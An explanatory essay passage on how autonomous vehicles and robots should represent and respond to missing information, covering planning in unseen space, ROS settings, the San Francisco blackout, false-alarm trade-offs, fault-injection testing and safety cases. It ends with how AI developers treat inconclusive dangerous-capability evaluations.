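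SANDO also shows how a restrictive default can trap a vehicle. If a route planner blocks everywhere a moving obstacle might reach, the blocked region may shift in the next cycle to include the drone's own position. Planning then fails because no route can start inside a blocked region. SANDO's route planner therefore penalizes routes through such regions instead of blocking them, and the system enforces the strict limits only when it computes the trajectory.

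If the drone cannot find a new plan, it hovers at the end of its last one. Kondo and colleagues note that this is safe only until the end of the period the plan covered, because an obstacle may arrive later. A drone could fly away from obstacles instead, but that works only if it is faster than all of them and has open space around it. The researchers regard the general case as unsolved.

### What "optimal" can mean when the map is unknown

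With a complete map, the best route is the fastest one that avoids every obstacle. In *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) show that this is not a fair standard for judging a robot without a map. They imagine a robot whose stopping distance at top speed is longer than its sensor range. The car in the example above would be in this position at 20 metres per second, where it needs 43 metres to stop and can see only 30. If the area happens to be empty, the fastest option is to accelerate to top speed and go straight to the goal. But a robot that does this will crash if there is a wall far enough along the way, because its sensors will detect the wall too late for it to stop.

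Janson and colleagues therefore call a policy safe only if its actions avoid collision in every environment that agrees with what the robot has observed so far. This rules out any state from which the robot could not avoid a collision if all unseen space were solid. They define the optimal route as the one that best meets the planning objective while obeying this rule at every step. They prove that a safe policy can achieve this optimum if it starts with a correct guess about the map.

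The robot plans its route as if its guess about unseen space were true, but never relies on the guess for safety. An old floor plan or a learned model can supply the guess. When the robot decides how fast it may go, it treats unseen space as occupied, so a wrong guess makes it lose time but not crash. SANDO similarly treats unseen space as free in its route planner and as occupied in its trajectory planner.

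In simulated mazes, the resulting vehicle took wide turns at corners, although nobody had programmed it to. A wide turn is longer, but it lets the vehicle see around the corner earlier, so it does not have to slow down as much.

Janson and colleagues also compared their method with a Bayesian planner by Charles Richter and colleagues, which learned the probability of a collision from 50,000 simulated hallways. The Bayesian planner could match the new method's travel time only by accepting a collision probability of roughly 5%. With its designers' settings, that probability fell towards zero, but its travel time rose steeply.

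This weakens the Bayesian case less than it seems to, because Janson and colleagues attribute their advantage mostly to planning ahead for what the robot will see later, which the other planner did not do. A Bayesian planner that looked equally far ahead would probably also take wide turns. The simulations also had no moving obstacles or sensor errors. When obstacles move, they can enter space that the robot has seen to be free, so the guarantee then also needs something like SANDO's margins.

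### Defaults in robot software

How a robot treats unseen space often depends on a settings file. Nav2 is the current navigation package for ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used collection of open-source robot software. The robot's map is an occupancy grid in which each cell can be free, occupied or unknown. Nav2's reference page *Costmap 2D* lists a setting called track_unknown_space, which is off by default. Unknown space then counts as free, but if the setting is turned on, unknown cells keep their own value, 255.

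The older ROS 1 software has the same setting with the same default. According to the ROS Wiki, whoever uses the map can interpret unknown cells "as they see fit". This choice can be arbitrary. The wiki says early versions treated cells marked as unknown in a saved map as occupied if tracking was off.

The route planner has a separate setting. In ROS 1 it is called allow_unknown, it is on by default, and it determines whether the planner may route the robot through unknown cells. The two settings combine as follows:

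| Map tracks unknown space | Planner allows unknown space | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off (default) | On (default) | Routes can cross unseen space, because the map shows it as free |
| Off | Off | The same, because the planner receives no unknown cells to avoid |
| On | On | Routes can cross unseen space, but the map still shows which cells are unknown |
| On | Off | Routes stay in space that the robot has seen to be free |

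Only one of the four combinations keeps the robot's route out of unknown space, and reaching that combination takes two changes. In the second row, the robot plans routes through unknown space even though an engineer has forbidden them.

This happened to So Young (2021), in *move_base generating path in unknown space*, a question on a ROS help forum. So Young's robot was exploring and mapping a building. It kept planning routes through unseen areas even though So Young had set the planner not to allow them and checked that the value was false. Another user explained that the map was converting unknown space to free space before the planner received it. So Young had seen advice about the tracking setting but assumed it did not apply, because the configuration file listed no map layers. However, the software had loaded a default set of layers.

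So Young then turned tracking on in the global map, which the robot uses to plan its whole route. So Young turned tracking off in the local map, which the robot uses to steer around nearby obstacles, because the local planner worked with it off. That planner apparently could not handle cells marked as having no information, and turning tracking off removed those markings.

This is the reverse of SANDO's arrangement. SANDO allows paths through unseen space in the long-range planner, where a mistake causes a detour, but forbids them in the short-range planner, where it causes a collision. On So Young's robot, the part that steers cannot distinguish unseen floor from clear floor. The risk is limited while the robot follows a route through known space, but grows if it has to swerve around something into an area it has not seen.

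Letting a robot enter unknown cells by default is safe only if the robot can stop within its sensor range, and nothing in the setting checks that. There is still a reasonable case for the default, because a robot that starts with an empty map and refuses to enter unknown cells may be unable to plan a route, and a new user would conclude the software was broken. Many small indoor robots also move slowly enough to stop when an obstacle comes into view.

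By default, the ROS 1 navigation software does not respond to space that no sensor has ever observed, but it stops the robot if the robot's position data are older than a set tolerance. The ROS Wiki suggests that a delay of 0.2 seconds may be acceptable and one of 8 seconds is not. Engineers can also set how often each sensor should report, so that the robot does not keep driving after a sensor fails.

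### Leaving the unknown state

The system should end its response to an unknown when evidence about the missing fact arrives. On a ROS map, a laser beam can supply that evidence, because the software traces each beam from the sensor and marks the cells it passes through as free.

The amount of evidence needed to mark space as known is also a setting. Some ROS maps divide the space above each patch of floor into a column of cells, then reduce the column to one value. According to the ROS Wiki, a column counts as known if the number of unknown cells in it is within a set limit. In Nav2's example configuration, a column has 16 cells and the limit is 15, so observing a single cell is enough. A laser beam at ankle height can pass under a table and cause the patch to be marked as free, even though the robot's upper half would hit the tabletop. A better rule for leaving the unknown state would require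 observations over the robot's full height.

Evidence that a place is free also goes out of date. A cell that was free s seconds ago can now contain anything that was within u × s of it, where u is again the top speed of a hidden object. In two seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second could have reached the cell from three metres away. The system should therefore mark cells as unknown again as time passes, starting with those nearest to unseen space, much as the unknown state spreads along a railway line when a train stops reporting.

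Deleted objects need the same treatment. SANDO stops tracking a moving object if no new measurement arrives within a set time, so that it can discard objects that have left the camera's view or stopped moving, but the object may still be nearby. SANDO's guarantee depends on the assumption that every untracked moving object is in unseen space. When tracking stops, the system should therefore mark the area where the object was last seen, and everywhere it could have reached since, as unknown. Kondo and colleagues define unknown cells as those that the sensor has not yet observed, so it is not clear that this area would become unknown.

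Even a good exit rule can make a system switch back and forth if the evidence hovers around the limit. Suppose a robot slows down when fewer than 60% of its laser beams return a usable reading, as may happen in dust. Over eight scans, the percentages are 62, 58, 61, 59, 63, 72, 74 and 75. With a single limit at 60%, the robot slows down, speeds up, slows down and speeds up again within five scans. This wears the brakes, confuses people nearby and lets the robot speed up while it is still in the dust.

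Engineers usually prevent this by making the state harder to leave than to enter, which they call hysteresis. If the robot slows down below 60% but speeds up only after three scans in a row above 70%, it slows down once, at 58%, and speeds up once, at 75%. As a related safeguard, SANDO keeps part of the map labelled as moving for a set time, so that a brief gap in the sensor's view does not erase the label.

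The robot can safely wait for several scans before leaving the unknown state, because it stays slow in the meantime. A delay in entering the state is dangerous because the robot has not yet slowed down, as with Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe. When a full response is itself risky, such as an emergency stop in fast traffic, the system can immediately begin a mild one, such as easing off the accelerator, and confirm the problem before doing more.

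A minimum time in the unknown state also helps, provided that the system still needs evidence to leave when the time is up. The Qantas flight computers needed none after their 1.2-second hold. Designers should also limit how often the system may recover by itself. If a robot has entered the unknown state five times in ten minutes at the same doorway, a sixth attempt is unlikely to help, so the robot should stop somewhere out of the way and call a person.

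## Deciding how often the system may say unknown

The strongest practical objection to an explicit unknown state is that a system that reports "unknown" too readily stops too often, its stops create new hazards, and people learn to override it. Part of the problem is that a robot that calls a person for help needs someone free to answer. If hundreds of vehicles call at once, many will have to wait wherever they are.

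### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic signals. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding, and it waits until somebody answers.

Waymo (2026) described the result in a filing to California's utilities regulator. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports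 that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

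Neither set of figures shows how many unknowns were unnecessary. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. Its filing also does not give the number of requests in which the worker confirmed the car's choice. The city's count is probably too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency.

The blackout shows that requests from a fleet are not independent. Suppose ten workers each settle a request in 30 seconds, so they can handle 1,200 an hour. At 1,000 requests an hour, most cars wait only briefly. At 1,500, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a new request waits half an hour. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have to free them in a particular order.

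### Stopping in the wrong place

Too much caution can also contribute to crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review attributed most of the crashes to other drivers, but where the Waymo may have contributed, its mistake was almost always excessive caution.

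In one case, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Traffic went around it for 2 minutes and 18 seconds. Then an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

These cases do not show how often needless stops happen, because the sample excludes stops that cause no serious crash. They also need to be weighed against Waymo's estimate that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

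Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake. In November 2026, California banned them from its freeways after cars drove into active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then issued recalls over closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the recall notices by the car news site AutoSpies, describes a crash in May 2026. An officer directing traffic had waved the car to a stop. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. The car should have treated the instruction to stop as in force until it had evidence that the officer had withdrawn it. Making the cars less cautious everywhere could lead to more crashes of this kind.

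### How people respond to false alarms

*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) measured how one false alarm affects drivers. Eighty people drove in a simulator and received three alerts about an approaching emergency vehicle, one of them false. At the first real alert, drivers delayed the emergency vehicle by 1.58 seconds on average if they had not yet received a false alert, and by 8.45 seconds if they had. By the third alert, when both groups had received one real and one false alert, the order of those alerts no longer made a significant difference. A single false alarm can therefore slow drivers' response to the next real alert, but their trust seems to recover after a correct one.

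False alarms are routine in intensive care wards. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of alarms there require any action. In one survey covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

The evidence from driving is less one-sided. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites several simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even though more than 20% of the warnings were false.

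### False alarms per hour

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If even 0.1% of them wrongly return "unknown", the system has 36 false unknowns an hour.

Requiring five unknowns in a row can prevent far fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because a reflection that confuses a camera is usually still there a tenth of a second later. With independent errors, the chance of five in a row would be 0.001 to the power 5, and a false alarm would occur about once in three million years of driving. But if the 36 errors come from four reflections that each last for nine checks, all four still cause false alarms.

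*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) found this kind of persistence in a monitor that predicts conflicts between road users. The monitor's first version raised nine false alarms in 5.86 minutes of ordinary city driving. Each time, it labelled a routine pass "uncertain", counted that as half a conflict, and kept adding that value to a running average until the average crossed the threshold. Averaging over time did not prevent the false alarms because the label persisted.

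The filter also adds a delay. Five checks can take half a second from the moment a problem begins, and a car at 16 metres per second travels 8 metres in that time. In the earlier stopping-distance example, the extra half-second lowers the safe speed from 16.2 to 13.9 metres per second. Uber's braking suppression in Tempe also added a delay, of one second.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) measures both sides of this trade-off in simulations of a backup emergency brake that acts only after several consecutive detections. When objects crossed the car's path, the brake acted needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases (1.1%), but it acted in only 26,276 of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided, missing 24%. The paper justifies these misses by arguing that the main driving system should deal with any hazard that stays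 visible for longer.

Even a 1.1% rate of needless braking may be too high on a real road, where most crossings are harmless. If there are 100,000 harmless crossings for every 100 dangerous ones, the brake acts needlessly 1,100 times and correctly 76 times, so about 94% of its activations are false. The percentage of correct alarms therefore depends heavily on how common danger is in the test. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a collision monitor set to catch half of all collisions. In a simulator where about half the samples were collisions, 95% of its alarms were correct. On recorded city driving, between 46.5% and 63.1% were correct, depending on the planner.

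Production systems can keep the share of false alarms low. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic emergency braking in Li Auto's cars had more than 100 correct activations for each false one over more than a billion kilometres. The figure comes from Li Auto, which employs the researchers, and it does not show how many hazards the system missed.

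Engineers should count separate false alarms as well as the number of frames wrongly flagged. In *LSRE* (2025), hysteresis reduced false alarms from 8.29% of frames to 0.98% over 30 minutes of simulated driving. The remaining 0.98% is about 18 seconds, which could be one long interruption or dozens of short ones.

### The risk-coverage curve

A system can nearly always reduce its errors by answering less often. The risk-coverage curve shows how large the reduction is. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces the curve to work by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010. To draw it, engineers sort test cases by confidence, keep the most confident share, defer the rest and count the errors among the cases kept, as *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware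 Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does for cell samples.

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 patches of road as clear or blocked:

| Confidence needed to answer | Answered | Unknown | Errors | Error rate on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 0.70 | 950 | 50 | 28 | 2.9% |
| 0.90 | 850 | 150 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0.97 | 720 | 280 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 500 | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |

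If the detector's confidence contained no information, the error rate would stay at about 5% in every row.

Engineers can choose an operating point by comparing neighbouring rows. Raising the limit from 0.90 to 0.97 adds 130 unknowns and avoids five errors, or 26 unknowns per error avoided. Raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 adds 110 unknowns per error avoided. The best row is therefore 0.90 if an error is 20 times as bad as an unknown, and 0.97 if it is 100 times as bad. This method applies the reject rule for classifiers to measured errors instead of the model's own probabilities.

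Engineers can also set the highest error rate they will accept and choose the detector that answers most often within that limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) compares detectors this way. With a limit of 1%, this detector needs a threshold of 0.97 and answers 72% of cases. This comparison is more useful than the area under the whole curve, which includes operating points that nobody would use. The area is a common summary, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises it.

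The curve is imprecise because three errors in 500 answers are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%, so the last two rows may not really differ. Wang and colleagues note that examples close to the point where braking becomes justified are often ambiguous, because the people who label them tolerate different amounts of risk. The calculation also treats every unknown as equally harmful, although stopping on a tram line is clearly more dangerous than stopping at a kerb.

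### Using probability to manage unknowns

Probability is useful here even if the system keeps "unknown" as a separate value. It sets the threshold, as in the table, and it can also decide which unknown to deal with first. During the blackout, a worker might have had these four cars waiting:

| Position of the stopped car | Chance of harm in the next minute | Size of harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
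| Across a rail line | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| In a lane near a fire | 0.20 | 100 | 20 |
| At a dark junction | 0.50 | 10 | 5 |
| At the kerb | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

The numbers are invented, but they don't need to be exact because the ranking stays the same if any one of them is wrong by a factor of two. The California DMV already collects facts that could support such a ranking. Its *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* has codes for cars that block emergency vehicles or stop on rail tracks.

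Sensing works similarly. Suppose a camera can turn towards only one of two unseen areas. A pedestrian is behind a van with probability 0.02, and another look would detect that person 90% of the time. A distant junction has a pedestrian with probability 0.05, but a look would detect that person only 10% of the time. The chances of finding somebody are 0.018 at the van and 0.005 at the junction, so the camera should turn towards the van. The same reasoning made looking first the best choice for an unseen cell in the expected-loss example.

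### A probability inside, an unknown outside

A combined design acts on a detector's probability in conditions for which engineers have validated the detector, such as dry roads in daylight. In other conditions, it records "unknown" with the reason and uses a fixed response. A separate check, or gate, selects between the two methods based on the weather, speed, map and sensor health.

The gate is the weak point. Suppose a car makes a million decisions, 20,000 of them outside the validated conditions. The detector is wrong 0.1% of the time inside those conditions and 10% of the time outside:

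| Outside cases the gate catches | Errors inside | Errors outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 2,000 | 2,980 |
| 50% | 980 | 1,000 | 1,980 |
| 90% | 980 | 200 | 1,180 |

If the gate also wrongly flags 1% of the inside cases, it adds 9,800 needless unknowns to the 18,000 correct ones in the last row.

A Bayesian would replace the gate with a probability. If there is a 10% chance that the car is outside its validated conditions, and its error rate is 0.1% inside them and 10% outside, the overall chance of error is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.1%. The car can slow down gradually as that chance rises. This is better than a sudden switch if the 10% error rate outside is right, but few tests support that figure because engineers have not validated those conditions. If the true rate outside is 50%, the overall chance of error is 5.1%.

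A monitor can behave very differently outside its domain. The revised monitor in *Gating Before Commitment* raised 0.34 false alarms a minute on city driving and 7.5 a minute on highway recordings, which were outside its domain. According to the paper, the rates are not strictly comparable because the two sets used different sampling rates. The city figure also comes from only two alarms. Even so, a false alarm every eight seconds would make the car almost unusable on a highway, unless the gate had already kept it from driving there.

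Stopping exactly at the boundary is also dangerous, as in the freeway example, so the vehicle should begin its response while it is still inside its validated conditions and can choose where to stop. Construction zones are harder to detect because the weather, speed and map may all look normal, and a gate that checks only those will not react. Engineers also need separate error rates for conditions close to the limit, because an overall average can hide them. A detector that is wrong 0.05% of the time on dry roads and 1% of the time in drizzle averages about 0.1% if drizzle makes up 5% of the test.

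### Better sensing or relabelling

A company under pressure to reduce stops can install a better sensor, or it can lower the threshold and relabel unknown cases as clear. Both reduce the number of unknowns. Starting from the detector above with a limit of 0.90, the results might be:

| Change | Answered | Unknown | Errors | Errors among the 100 new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 150 | 10 | Not applicable |
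| Better sensor | 950 | 50 | 11 | 1 |
| Limit lowered to 0.70 | 950 | 50 | 28 | 18 |

The last column distinguishes relabelling from better sensing. Relabelling moves the system along the same risk-coverage curve, while better sensing improves the curve itself. Engineers can calculate the values in this column only if they run both versions of the system on the same cases and find out independently what was on the road.

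After the blackout, Waymo introduced alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as having lost power. The marking gives the cars new information, because a signal that looks dark is more likely to be dark during a known outage. To show that the crossings are as safe as before, Waymo would also need to report conflicts at the dark junctions its cars now cross without sending a request, but its filing doesn't include those figures.

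Unknowns can also go uncounted because of how they are defined. California counts a stoppage only after 120 seconds, so a company could halve its total by having its cars end their waits after 119. Publishing the full range of stop lengths would reveal this. Waymo's suspension of freeway rides will probably also reduce its unknowns, without any change to its sensors or thresholds, because its cars will encounter fewer closed lanes. Reporting unknowns per mile driven on each type of road would keep that reduction from being mistaken for better sensing.

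## Testing the design and reading inconclusive safety tests

A system that reports few unknowns may have good sensors, or it may fail to notice when information is missing. Engineers cannot tell which from its logs, because the system does not record unknowns it fails to notice. They can find out through fault injection, in which they deliberately remove or corrupt information and observe how the system responds.

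### Injecting an unknown

The engineer starts by listing the interfaces, the points where one component passes a value to another. A simple delivery vehicle might have four: from the lidar to the software that reads it, from that software to the map, from the map to the planner, and from the planner to the brakes. At each interface, the engineer injects each of the six sources of an unknown. At the lidar, the injections could be:

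| Source of the unknown | Injection |
|---|---|
| Not observed | Start the vehicle with the lidar unplugged |
| Out of date | Replay the last scan, once with its old timestamp and once with new ones |
| Invalid | Send plausible distances with the status "bad" |
| Contradictory | Replay a scan of an empty road while the camera shows a parked car |
| Not yet decidable | Pull a screen aside, so that the lidar has scanned the ground behind it only once |
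| Outside the model | Stretch a thin cable across the path |

The engineer then traces each injected fault to the vehicle's final action and checks whether the response was right, met the deadline, and appeared in the log, and whether the unknown state ended only after new evidence arrived.

Injecting a fault at the sensor tests whether the system detects the problem. An injection further along, such as sending "unknown" straight to the planner, tests whether later components respond to it. A vehicle can pass the second kind of test and still be dangerous because its lidar software never sends "unknown".

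Some tests introduce faults that the system is unlikely to detect. For example, if the engineer replays an old scan with new timestamps, the system can detect the replay only by comparing the scan with another measurement, such as the movement of the wheels. If the vehicle keeps driving, the engineer should record a gap in the design, even if every component met its specification.

Six sources at four interfaces make 24 tests and 276 possible pairs. Pairs matter because one fault can disable the check for another, as on the Qantas flight, where a self-test needed data that the unit had already marked invalid. Engineers can start with pairs that share a cause, such as mud covering both the lidar and the camera.

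### A test sheet for a blocked lidar

Suppose the delivery vehicle approaches a bend at 8 metres per second with 20 metres of clear road in view. A foam wall stands just beyond that distance. The engineer closes an opaque shutter over the lidar, which is the only sensor that can confirm the road is clear.

The vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 8 metres to stop. That leaves 12 metres, which it covers in 1.5 seconds, so braking must begin within that time. The engineer sets a deadline of 1 second, which leaves 4 metres to spare.

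| Check | Pass | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar software | Reports "bad: blocked" within 0.3 seconds | Sends an empty list of obstacles with the status "good" |
| Map | Leaves unseen ground unknown, and lets old "free" cells expire | Marks the ground ahead as free |
| Planner | Receives "unknown" and its cause within 0.5 seconds | Receives "no obstacle" |
| Response | Braking begins within 1 second, and the vehicle stops within 20 metres | The vehicle slows only when the camera recognises the wall |
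| Log | Contains the time, cause, raw readings and action | Contains only "stopped" |
| Exit | The vehicle waits for three clear scans in a row that cover its full height | The vehicle sets off again after a timeout |

The vehicle has to pass every row. If the camera happens to recognise the wall, the vehicle may stop in time even though the map showed the road as free. The engineer should therefore repeat the test without the wall.

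Leaving the "unknown" state needs separate test runs. In one, the shutter stays closed for ten minutes, longer than any timeout in the software. In another, it opens for a single scan and closes again. The engineer also needs runs with a clean lidar, because without them a vehicle that stopped constantly would pass every row of the sheet. A film of dust is a harder test than a shutter because the readings thin out gradually and no single scan looks like a failure.

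Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt about the failure rate. A vehicle that fails 10% of the time would still pass 30 runs in a row about 4% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if n independent runs all pass, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. That upper limit is about 10% after 30 passes and about 1% after 300, and it applies only to the conditions tested.

### Two meanings of "unknown"

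ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that are dangerous even when they work as designed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says that ISO 21448 attributes this danger to incomplete requirements and to the system's technical limits, such as a sensor's range.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the designers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The designers then try to shrink the "unknown hazardous" group until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. "Unknown" here describes the designers, who have not thought of the scenario. A runtime unknown describes the system, which has registered that it lacks information. Either can occur without the other:

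| | The system registers an unknown | The system registers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Designers know the scenario | Mud blocks a lidar, and its software reports the fault | A track circuit misses a train, as Washington's engineers had seen in 2005 |
| Designers do not know it | A deer matches none of a classifier's classes | A car fails to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person |

Koopman and Widen give the worker as an example of what can happen when too few people in the training images wear yellow.

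Runtime unknowns can help designers find scenarios they missed. If a logged unknown matches no scenario on their list, they can investigate it and add one. They can also estimate the chance that the next unknown will be of a new kind, using a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of unknowns logged. If a fleet logs 2,000 unknowns and 40 kinds occur only once, the next unknown has about a 2% chance of being a new kind.

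That estimate covers only what the system registers. A log with no unknowns could come from a fleet that never met an unlisted scenario or from one that met some but failed to detect them. A separate team can measure how often the system detects them by inventing scenarios and keeping them from the developers until the day of the test. If the vehicle registers an unknown in 45 of 50 scenarios, it missed 10%, though the team, like the developers, may not have thought of the worst cases.

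Passing tests on listed scenarios is even weaker evidence about unlisted ones. Koopman and Widen criticise ISO 21448 for assuming that designers can find enough scenarios before release. This may be impossible if the hazards are "heavy-tailed", meaning there are very many kinds, each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles. In a million miles of testing, the developers would meet about 100, nearly all different. Fixing them all would reduce the combined rate by only 1%.

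A runtime unknown is valuable because it lets the car slow down for a hazard its designers didn't foresee. But the car has to notice that something is wrong, which a model trained on familiar scenes does badly. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, allows for doubt that remains at release and requires developers to track safety indicators in service. The number of unknowns of a new kind would be a sensible indicator.

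### Putting the results into a safety case

Test results need an argument, called a safety case, that connects them to a claim of safety. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), sets out a pattern for such arguments. It divides the main claim in two: the system is sufficiently safe within the operating context that its designers defined, and it remains so outside that context.

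The developer argues that, inside the operating context, the design deals with every hazardous scenario on a list. A separate argument must justify confidence that the list is complete and correct. ISO 21448's unknown scenarios belong in that second argument because each one is missing from the list.

Operation outside the operating context includes planned handovers to a human and unplanned excursions. The guidance covers how to show that the system recognises the context's boundary, manage transitions in both directions, and choose a strategy that minimises risk outside it. Runtime unknowns matter most here, because a system that does not register a missing condition cannot detect that it has crossed the boundary. The blocked-lidar sheet would mainly support the claim that the designers have managed hazardous failures. The surprise scenarios would be better evidence of whether the system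 recognises the boundary.

Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", which they acknowledge can be extremely difficult.

### What a single risk figure leaves out

The usual definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, often by multiplying them. Koopman and Widen object that this definition leaves out part of what people reasonably expect from a safe vehicle. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. None definitively harmed anyone, and in many such cases the car had stopped to avoid a crash.

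A total can also obscure who bears the risk. In one of their hypothetical cases, automation halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 150 of 1,000 deaths had been pedestrians, the total would fall to 500 while pedestrian deaths rose to 300. Many people would not accept such a system despite the lower total.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, which would usually include a limit on total risk alongside others such as obeying stop signs. Constraints work well with an explicit unknown state because a constraint can specify which fact the car must establish before it acts. For example, a car that has hit someone must not move until it has located that person. The Cruise car in San Francisco would have broken this rule no matter how low it had estimated the probability of dragging the pedestrian.

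A Bayesian could correctly reply that an expected-loss calculation can include anything, including blocked ambulances and an unfair distribution of deaths. But if each breach of a constraint is counted as a loss, enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it, and Koopman and Widen deny that this is always acceptable. They concede that a constraint may reduce net safety. Constraints can also conflict, such as when a car that should not move is blocking a fire engine. Designers then have to rank the constraints, which again requires some weighing of losses.

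### "No danger shown" in tests of AI models

Before releasing large AI models, companies test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a test finds no such ability, the model may lack it, or the test may have been too weak to reveal it. Calling the model safe in the second case is the same mistake as assuming a road is clear because the list of detected obstacles is empty.

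Some developers now have a rule for inconclusive safety tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets capability thresholds and increasingly strict levels of protection. Its policy as of May 2025 required the higher level of protection if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of the higher level, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below this threshold not to need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested.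 Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so it activated the protections while it continued testing.

The protections included software that blocks a narrow range of harmful answers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove them if it found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It therefore treated the undetermined model as it would a dangerous one, but recorded its status separately. Hybrid Train Detection handles an unknown stretch of track in the same way.

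OpenAI has a similar system, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under it, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development too. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

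### Tests that can only rule danger out

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the logic of such a rating. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model and was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding serious vulnerabilities, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It used one test for each skill.

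OpenAI considers good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for instance, had no active defenders. Failing one test can therefore rule out High, but passing all three doesn't show whether the model is High. Earlier models had failed at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so the company could no longer rule out High and applied the safeguards.

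A model's score also depends on how testers count refusals. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 biology questions right, gets 20 wrong and refuses the other 30. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures, 71% if they are left out, and 80% if they count as successes. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model. A refusal resembles an "unevaluated" action, and OpenAI treats it as dangerous. This choice can matter because an earlier model refused, or withheld the harmful part of its answer, on 30% of the questions in one test.

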